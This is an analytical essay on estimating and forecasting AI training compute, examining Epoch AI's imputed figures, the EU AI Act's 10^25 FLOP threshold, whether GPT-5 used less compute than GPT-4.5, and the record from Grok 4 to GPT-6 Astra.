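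Epoch AI also declined to impute training compute for reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which work through a problem at length before answering. This extra work raises their scores, but it happens when people use the model, so it isn't part of training compute. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1's GPQA Diamond score matches what the curve predicts for a model with about nine times GPT-4o's training compute. Taken literally, that would be 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make o1 one of the largest runs on the list. Epoch AI treats the ninefold difference as the benefit of reasoning training and leaves o1's compute blank.

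The method is thus least suitable for the newest leading models, which account for most of the important missing figures. Using it for them would require a set of recent reasoning models with known compute, and leading developers publish few such figures. Epoch AI also warns against using imputed figures to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because those figures were estimated from the scores. The database marks imputed figures so that analysts can exclude them.

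### Two forecasts of the counts

In the spring of 2025, Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning each published a forecast of how many models would pass these thresholds.

Epoch AI first projects the compute of each year's largest training run by multiplying hardware spending, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. In its median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the hardware for it costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI then assumes that other runs will be distributed below the largest much as they were from 2010 to 2024, with an adjustment for how many models use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest. Finally, it extrapolates the number of notable models released each year, draws that many from the distribution and counts those above each threshold. The result is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

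Two other scenarios show how uncertain these projections are. In the conservative one, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the largest run, which gives about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and 61 by 2030. In the aggressive one, spending reaches $1 trillion and over 50 models a year come near the largest run by 2030, which gives about 80 models by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

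Kumar and Manning divide up the total compute used for AI. They assume that this total grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of 3.4-fold from another forecast and 6.3-fold from Epoch AI's data. They allocate 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. The largest model of the year typically gets between 5% and 50% of the training compute. They divide compute among the other models based on data from 2017 to 2023, in which models of one size class together used about ten times as much compute as models a tenth of their size. Runs within a factor of ten of the largest therefore get about 90% of the total. The simulation fills each size class with random models until the compute for that class runs out, and Kumar and Manning repeat it 1,000 times.

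The table compares the median forecasts. The brackets show 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning, and the conservative and aggressive scenarios for Epoch AI.

| Models above the threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP, Kumar and Manning | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
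| 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI | 10 | 30 (10–80) | 80 | – |

The forecasts for the end of 2026 are close but not independent, because both draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models and are affected by its missing compute figures.

Epoch AI considered this problem and judged it small. Its projection uses only models with a compute estimate, which were 44 of the 70 notable base models in 2023. It extrapolated both counts and got 61 models with estimates compared with 88 in total for 2025, and 140 compared with 155 for 2030. The gap between the two counts is much smaller than the gap between its scenarios.

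I would put less weight on this argument than Epoch AI does.

The gap narrows only because the projection extends each series at its past growth rate, 18% a year for models with compute estimates and 12% for all notable models. These rates imply that the share of notable models with a compute estimate will rise from 63% in 2023 to 90% in 2030. But Epoch AI notes that leading developers have been publishing fewer training details, and that the number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021.

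In Epoch AI's sensitivity analysis, the near-term count of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many models come close to the largest training run. If the leading models are the ones missing compute estimates, the database undercounts models near the largest run, and the forecast starts too low.

Both forecasts did reasonably well on past data. Epoch AI's method missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of five across four thresholds when given data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when given data only up to 2019. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contain every recorded count from 2020 to 2023, though their main assumptions come partly from those same years. Their median forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, against Epoch AI's count of 24. But they set the compute of the largest 2024 model to GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch AI imputed from benchmark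 scores. All these tests compare forecasts with recorded models, so they don't measure how well either method predicts the true number.

### Scoring a forecast against an incomplete count

Suppose the database has 40 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. Barring errors in the estimates, Kumar and Manning's interval of 12 to 38 was too low, since any missing models would only raise the total. If the database has eight, nobody can tell whether the interval was too high, because four or more of the missing models may be above the threshold.

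Scoring forecasts on a lower bound alone favours high forecasts. One standard way to handle a censored outcome is to give forecasters credit for the probability they put on "at least eight", so a forecaster who was certain of a thousand models would get full marks.

A fair score also requires an upper bound, which means identifying models that are definitely under the threshold. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP helps with this, even though it gives no totals. Limits on a developer's hardware can rule out other models.

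When a count is known only to lie between two bounds, a forecast interval is right if it contains the whole range between them, wrong if it contains none of it, and unresolved otherwise. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 gives a rough range of 33 to 55 models above 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of that year, 32 to 64, contains the whole range, although another half-year of releases could still have pushed the count past 64. Their median of 45 falls inside the range, so even if it had been a forecast for the date of the list, we couldn't tell whether it was too high or too low.

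Scoring only recorded models would be simpler, but a forecast could then fail just because companies stopped disclosing compute. Epoch AI's report is ambiguous about which models its projection counts. It describes the projection as covering notable models whose compute Epoch can estimate, but also as covering any new run over the threshold that would enter the notable database, which a model can do without a compute figure. At the 2023 ratio of 44 to 70, a forecast of 30 recorded models would correspond to about 48 in total. A forecaster should settle before the deadline whether the number refers to recorded models or to all models.

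Scoring in January 2027 would miss many estimates for 2026 models, because the database lags releases by a few months. Kumar and Manning left 2024 out of their fit for the same reason. It would be better to wait a year and then count models by release date.

### Thresholds in law and confidential figures

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for models with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). In the United States, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework set the threshold for "controlled models" at 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration moved to rescind the framework in May 2025. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26 FLOP, and according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), it counts retraining towards the total.

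The European threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the European Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update and that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months.

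Regulators may know much more about compute than the public does. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must include supporting information. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice includes a field for training compute, to at least two significant figures. The Commission's AI Office can request that figure, national authorities get only the order of magnitude, and confidentiality rules cover both.

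The form also asks for the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the chip-days. The AI Office could check a declared compute total against the operations implied by the parameters and data, and again against the chip-days. For a mixture-of-experts model, it would also need the number of parameters active on each token, because the form asks only for total parameters.

The Commission has been able to demand such documentation since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). The AI Office made its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Huxiu, the requests concerned systemic risk and went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other developers. The AI Office may therefore already have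 compute totals for models whose figures are missing from Epoch AI's database.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list seems to have appeared yet. A list would give forecasters a better count of models above 10^25 FLOP, even without compute totals, but it would not match Epoch AI's list exactly. The Commission can add models under the threshold, and developers can argue that a model over it poses no systemic risk. Kumar and Manning point out that video generators such as Sora may not count as general-purpose models, and that the law doesn't cover models available only outside the EU.

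It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. According to Huxiu's article, the Act's main duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, which would leave out models still in testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. If the narrower reading is right, a company could train the world's largest model for its own use without having to report its compute to the Commission.

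## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, a newer model that used less compute

Each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT series used to take around a hundred times as much compute as the last, so it was safe to assume that a new flagship model with no compute figure had taken more than the one before. In 2025, before GPT-5's release, a commenter on the prediction-market question *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* reasoned in a similar way and expected about 10^27 FLOP. Grok-3 had come out in February at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, compute for the largest models was doubling about every five months, and the commenter thought GPT-5 would probably follow Grok-3 by four to seven months.

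OpenAI released GPT-5 that August without disclosing its training compute. In September, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which was released six months earlier. If so, the commenter's guess was probably at least five times too high.

The conclusion covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 if experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

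### Why OpenAI might have trained a smaller model

Epoch AI's explanation starts with the relative cost of pretraining and post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers put around 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training. Then new techniques for training reasoning models made extra post-training so much more useful that tripling it helped a model at least as much as tripling pretraining. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, so tripling the pretraining would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add $4 million.

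Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. In the illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as the $202 million model. The tenfold figure is rough, since it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, to get a still better model, because it lacked the time, data and chips for experiments. Post-training at a new scale takes many trial runs, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and good training tasks take time to design. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to users, but Epoch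 AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

All of this is plausible, but most of it is about what made sense for OpenAI to do, which is weaker evidence than a parameter count or a record of chip-hours would be.

### How much compute GPT-4.5 took

Whether GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 obviously depends on the figure for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's own evidence supports two quite different ones.

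Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, three times its figure for GPT-4. This is one of the seven figures that Epoch AI imputed from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending for 2024, it started from the hardware instead, because it knew more about GPT-4.5's chips and training time than about its FLOP. Satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate suggested 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days. (Both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.)

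These inputs are enough for a separate estimate. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second in the sixteen-bit format common in training. With 30% utilisation and the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, the total is

63,000 chips × 122 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is three times the figure on the list. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, utilisation would have to be as low as 21% to give 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

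Other outside estimates are close to the hardware estimate. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* reports estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute, from five times the parameters and twice the data, but no released numbers support them. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump". He may have been counting gains from better methods as well as raw compute. He also said that OpenAI had to train across more than one cluster, so the Arizona site may not have held all the chips, though training across several sites tends to be less efficient.

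The same page lists OpenAI's prices. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and ten times as much per output token. Prices include a profit margin and are a crude guide to size, but such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the imputed figures, according to which GPT-4.5 used only 1.7 times as much training compute as GPT-4o.

The table shows how much the result depends on the choice. The last column gives the post-training compute GPT-5 would need to match GPT-4.5's total training compute, assuming OpenAI used as much pretraining compute for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, also an imputed figure).

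| Basis of the estimate | GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Post-training GPT-5 would need to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 | 0.7 times its pretraining |
| Hardware, low ends of both ranges | 9.2 × 10^25 | 4 | 1.4 times |
| Hardware, middle | 2.0 × 10^26 | 9 | 4 times |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10 | 4.5 times |
| Hardware, high ends of both ranges | 4.2 × 10^26 | 20 | 10 times |

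For OpenAI's reasoning models up to December 2024, Epoch AI assumed that post-training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as the base model. It also cites an estimate that developers can increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would have grown a hundredfold by the time GPT-5 came out. If the share started at 1%, GPT-5's post-training compute would equal its pretraining compute, for a total of 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the imputed figure for GPT-4.5 and well under half of the middle hardware figure. If the share started at 30%, the total would be 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, far above every row of the table.

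So Epoch AI's claim holds only if post-training grew more slowly than that or started from a low base. Its argument that OpenAI ran short of data and time matters more here than the tenfold reduction in pretraining. If GPT-4.5 took only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the two models are about equally likely to have taken more compute. If it took around 2 × 10^26, "very likely" seems fair. The hardware evidence is better than the benchmark evidence, so GPT-5 probably did take less, but the list of large models makes the support for this claim look much weaker than it is.

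The ranking also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI leaves open whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated training data for it. If it should, and if OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to generate training data for GPT-5, then GPT-5 used more compute by definition, because its total would include GPT-4.5's.

### A real pause or missing figures

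GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. At that rate, compute would have grown 56-fold over the period. The compute record still rose, with Grok-3 using about 22 times as much as GPT-4. But growth in the compute behind the most capable models, which were often not the largest, seems to have paused.

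Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that the pause was real but temporary, and that a shortage of chips was one of its two causes. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. Even 200,000 H100s would need almost five months at 40% utilisation, and a three-month run would need 325,000. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, which would leave about 280,000 chips for everything else, including the experiments that come before a large run. Few single sites were big enough for such a run.

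The other cause was that improving models through reasoning training took less compute than scaling up pretraining. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

A less favorable explanation for GPT-5's lower compute is that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and You believes that OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, offers evidence against this explanation. It uses the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 to relate benchmark scores to pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as this relationship predicts for ten times GPT-4's compute, or slightly better. If GPT-4.5 used only three times GPT-4's compute,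 it beat the prediction by more, so the uncertainty about its compute doesn't support the claim that scaling had failed.

*Transformer*'s account is not independent of Epoch AI's. Its main source on chips is You, and its writer discloses having copy-edited the Epoch AI article.

The other interpretation is that growth continued where outsiders couldn't see it. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years. It says this probably understates growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts. Stanford HAI is more confident about training compute, which it says has kept rising and can be estimated by outsiders. That confidence seems slightly too high, since one organisation's two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor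 of three.

The evidence for a pause has gaps of its own. Epoch AI names o3 as a model that took less than three times GPT-4's compute, but its list has no figure for o3. It names Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a model above that multiple, but the list has Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25, or 2.5 times GPT-4. (Meta was still training Behemoth, and the estimate was preliminary.)

Chip counts can settle part of the dispute because they limit how large an unrecorded training run could have been. If all 500,000 of OpenAI's GPUs had been H100s and had spent three months on a single run at 40% utilisation, they would have performed 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. A hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have taken 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, so OpenAI was not hiding a run of that size in early 2025. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, however, would have needed only about a fifth of the chips for three months, and could easily be missing from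 the data.

The same ceiling doesn't apply to Google, which has its own chips and for whose Gemini 2.5 Pro we have only a lower bound on training compute. The pause at 10^27 FLOP was probably real for OpenAI. Missing figures could explain much of the pause below that level and at Google.

### The forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the pause would end, with GPT-6 taking much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, mainly because post-training would not stay a small share of the total. Tripling post-training adds only 2% to total compute when it starts at 1% of the total, but doubles the total when it starts at half. Epoch AI thought the current growth in post-training could not last much more than a year. OpenAI was also about to have far more chips. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "well over 1 million GPUs" by the end of 2025.

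Epoch AI expected training compute to return to its earlier growth, "though perhaps not for long", and cautioned that developers might run short of good pretraining data or of tasks for reinforcement learning.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 has held up well. Our World in Data gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 4.5 times the tenfold estimate for GPT-4.5 and 15 times the imputed one, so the forecast would still hold even if the new figure were off by a fairly large amount. The hardware is also consistent with the new estimate. According to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company used more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which are newer and faster than the H100.

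It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has returned to the earlier trend. GPT-6 Astra came 19 months after GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, compute grew about 5.5-fold a year between them, slightly faster than the fivefold trend. If it used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, compute grew only about 2.6-fold a year. Measuring from GPT-4 avoids the disputed figure and gives growth of about threefold a year over three and a half years. If compute had grown fivefold a year since GPT-4, OpenAI would by now have reached 5.9 × 10^27 FLOP, about six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

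## The compute record from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra may be below OpenAI's old trend, but it has the highest compute estimate of any model so far. The previous record holder was Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI's estimates give this sequence of records since GPT-4:

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimate (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous record |
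|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 1.9 |

Grok 3 raised the record ninefold, but over the next 19 months the record only doubled. At fivefold growth a year, it would have risen about twelvefold. Either the largest runs stopped growing as fast, or some of them are missing from the table.

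### How Epoch AI estimated Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour of work by one Nvidia H100 chip). It inferred this from what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. R&D World reported around 200 million GPU-hours for Grok 3. If Epoch AI started from that figure, it assumed an increase of about 23%.

At the H100's peak speed in sixteen-bit arithmetic, the hours allow at most

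246 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI's total of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP therefore implies a utilisation of 57%. That is above the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical for large runs. At 30–50%, Grok 4 would have used between 2.6 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The figures for Grok 3 are even harder to reconcile, since 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 200 million hours would require 65% utilisation.

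The most likely explanation is that xAI trained mostly in eight-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs eight-bit operations twice as fast as sixteen-bit ones, and Epoch AI counts the two equally. Utilisation would then be 29% for Grok 4 and 32% for Grok 3, which is unremarkable. But this explanation is a guess, and if it is wrong, both estimates are probably too high.

*xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026) summarises an article in The Information that put xAI's chip utilisation at 11%, against about 40% at other labs. At 11%, Grok 4 would have used only about 10^26 FLOP. That is probably much too low, because the report is from 2026, later than the Grok 4 estimate, and attributes the low figure partly to intermittent training. The 246 million chip-hours shouldn't include hours when a chip had no work.

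xAI's own statements don't settle the matter, because the company made several tenfold claims about different things. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. According to R&D World, co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as any rival model, which he could hardly have known. Musk said that training had grown by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, or "100 times more training than Grok 2".

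Musk can't have been counting operations alone. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a hundred times that is 3 × 10^27. A cluster of 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than 14 months to perform that many operations, but Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3. Musk may have included gains in training efficiency. xAI wrote that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as efficient, and by Epoch AI's estimates Grok 4 used about 17 times as much training compute as Grok 2. Multiplying the two gives roughly 100, though this may be a coincidence.

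xAI also wrote that it had used its whole 200,000-GPU cluster for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". If this means as many operations as Grok 3's pretraining, Grok 4's total could be as high as 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP, almost exactly the estimate for Astra. If it means as many chip-hours, the total is much lower, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which makes poor use of the chips. Another 200 million hours at 15% utilisation would add 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, for a total of 5.7 × 10^26.

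Epoch AI's estimate implies only 46 million hours beyond Grok 3's 200 million, which is less than ten days on the full cluster. That seems too low for the training xAI described, and the estimate's operations per hour seem too high for sixteen-bit arithmetic. These errors would partly cancel out, so 5 × 10^26 FLOP is still a reasonable central guess, but it is too uncertain for the small difference from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 to mean much. Grok 4 probably used more compute than Grok 3, given xAI's emphasis on additional reinforcement learning, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it used 10% more or twice as much.

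Epoch AI also estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, and gets the same result whether it uses chip rental prices or the price of the hardware plus electricity. This agreement doesn't help verify the compute figure, because both calculations depend on the estimated length of training. Epoch AI warns of "significant uncertainty" in the training hours but calls them "known" when explaining the cost calculation.

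### What is public about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It described the model's training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI did not give a total in FLOP. Our World in Data announced the estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP without a method or a confidence label.

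Epoch AI probably did not infer the figure from benchmark scores. The six models in the comparison tables of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. These scores are too close to the top of the scale for the method to work, and several of Astra's other scores are at or near 100%.

The hardware is a more likely basis for an estimate. Astra's chips are Nvidia's Grace Blackwells, with a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in sixteen-bit arithmetic and twice that in eight-bit. The table shows what 100,000 of them could do at 40% utilisation.

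| Length of the run | Sixteen-bit | Eight-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 120 days | 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 180 days | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

The estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP corresponds to about 109 days of training at sixteen-bit precision or 54 days at eight-bit precision. Both durations are plausible, but so is total compute two or three times as high, and "more than 100,000" sets no upper limit on the number of chips.

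Even the chip count is easy to misread. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes Nvidia's chief executive as writing "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", and in one sentence describes this as 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so an estimate based on that sentence would be 7.2 million GPUs, which is 72 times too high. The headline has the right number, and the article also quotes Brockman, who called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs".

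Under Epoch AI's rules, an estimate based on a public chip count and a guessed training time would probably count as "likely" (within a factor of ten) or "speculative" (within a factor of about 30). The hardware narrows the range somewhat, because a run on 100,000 of these chips is unlikely to have used less than 3 × 10^26 FLOP unless it was very short or inefficient.

The date Astra's estimate entered the database is also unclear, because Epoch AI's *Changelog* covers changes to the documentation, not new models. It must have appeared between early September and 26 November, when Our World in Data retrieved its data.

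Astra's estimate is 1.9 times Grok 4's, a small lead given how rough the estimates are. If both were labeled "confident" (within a factor of three) and their errors were independent, the chance that Astra's run was larger would be about 75%, or about 62% if both were labeled "likely". The chips are stronger evidence that it was larger. In sixteen-bit arithmetic, 100,000 Grace Blackwells are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, so they would match Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in 41 days. A flagship run shorter than six weeks would be surprising, so Astra probably used more compute than Grok 4.

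### Fourteen months without a new record

No model released in the nearly fourteen months between Grok 4 and Astra has a higher compute estimate than Grok 4. Many leading models came out in that time, including GPT-5 and the models OpenAI's tables compare with Astra (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). xAI also released Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, the latter covered in Thompson's *xAI* by 9 July 2026. Most of the newest models have no compute estimate, and any of those without one could in principle have broken the record without changing the chart.

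The record probably fell before September. *GPT 6*, a page of notes on the model, quotes a 26 August report that Astra was already running experiments inside OpenAI's code base, which a model can do only once it is largely trained. So for at least part of the summer, Grok 4's run was the largest in the database, although OpenAI probably had a larger one. The database dates each run by the model's publication, so a record always appears later than the training behind it.

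It is harder to judge whether a model released before Astra also used more compute than Grok 4, but the hardware to train one existed by late 2025. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do the work of about 70 GPT-4 training runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. At 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP per run, that is about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would have grown fourfold over the period in which the compute record did not change.

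Capacity is weak evidence of a large run, though. Epoch AI's list of the largest sites ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first for June 2025, with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a three-month run there would have used 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Astra. Yet Anthropic has since said that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 FLOP.

OpenAI's remarks limit how much compute its other models could have used. If Astra was its largest run ever, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest all used less. One of them may still have used more than Grok 4. Brockman's remark rules out only earlier runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, and a 90-day sixteen-bit run on 80,000 Grace Blackwells at 40% utilisation would reach 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Any such run was smaller than Astra's, so if the estimates for Grok 4 and Astra are right, omitting it understated the record by a factor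 of less than 1.9.

xAI probably did not beat its own record with Grok 4.20. alby13 (2026), a personal blog that relays statements by Musk, gives that model 500 billion parameters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, pretraining it with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 167 trillion tokens, five times what DeepSeek-V4-Pro used. If Grok 4.20 activates only some of its parameters on each token, the requirement would be higher still. Reinforcement learning could have added to the total, but it would have had to add a lot.

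According to the same blog, xAI was training seven models at once in April 2026. One was far larger, with 10 trillion parameters, and its pretraining was to take about two months. To match Astra's training compute in that time at 40% utilisation, xAI would have needed the equivalent of 460,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* attributes about three times as many, 1.5 million, to xAI's Colossus 2 site in November 2026, so xAI could perhaps have matched Astra. That is less likely if utilisation was as low as the 11% in ypyl's summary, because 500,000 GPUs at that rate do only as much work as about 140,000 at 40%. The blog is also a weak source, and xAI's schedules have often slipped.

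Outsiders can say the least about Google's training compute. When SemiAnalysis called xAI's first Colossus site the largest single cluster in operation, it set Google apart as a "master of multi-datacenter-training". If Google spreads one run over several sites, the size of its largest site doesn't limit the size of the run. OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures don't help estimate the compute behind Google's models either.

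Some released model seems more likely than not to have passed 5 × 10^26 FLOP before Astra. By the spring of 2026, at least three companies could have trained a model with that much compute. The most probable candidates are a Gemini model and one of OpenAI's models from 2026. The evidence for a run several times the size of Grok 4's is poor. Such a run would have occupied a large part of a leading company's hardware for months, and comments from the two companies that have discussed their runs both count against it.

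### "Largest", "largest known" and "highest estimate"

Our World in Data wrote that GPT-6 Astra "holds the highest estimate". This wording is accurate whatever the missing figures turn out to be, since anyone can check it by sorting the database. Calling Astra's training run the largest would be a claim about every run, including those of companies that publish nothing.

"Largest known" is easy to misunderstand. A reader could reasonably take "the largest known run" to mean that Epoch AI had compared all the runs it knew of, when it had compared only those with a compute figure. Google's training run for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, is known in the ordinary sense, although nobody outside Google knows its size.

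Claims about the largest training run or data centre often omit the qualifier "known", even at Epoch AI. In a summary of its data and findings, Epoch AI calls Grok 4 "the largest known training run to date", at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and also uses "known" for data centres. But its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calls Grok 4 "the largest training run to date". One panel on the *Trends in AI* dashboard is headed "Largest AI data center", while its text describes the "largest known" one.

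The careful version also went out of date. In September 2026 its qualifier was still correct, but after Astra came out it named the wrong model. The summary lists Epoch AI's data on which companies use AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) dates that release to 9 September 2026, so the line about Grok 4 was still there at least six days after Astra came out. This was probably neglect, since the same summary puts the database at 3,200 models when it had over 3,700.

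Other organizations tend to use firmer wording than Epoch AI does. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Its background text calls Grok 4 "the largest model to date", citing Epoch AI. Its resolution rules are more precise. They rely on a developer's statement or, failing that, on Epoch AI's estimate regardless of its confidence label, so in practice forecasters are predicting the highest estimate.

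That matters here because Astra's estimate is just short of the threshold. The question would resolve as "yes" if Epoch AI revised the estimate upwards by 7%, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the figure. Half the combinations in the table of possible runs above are clearly over 10^27 FLOP, and two more are almost exactly on it.

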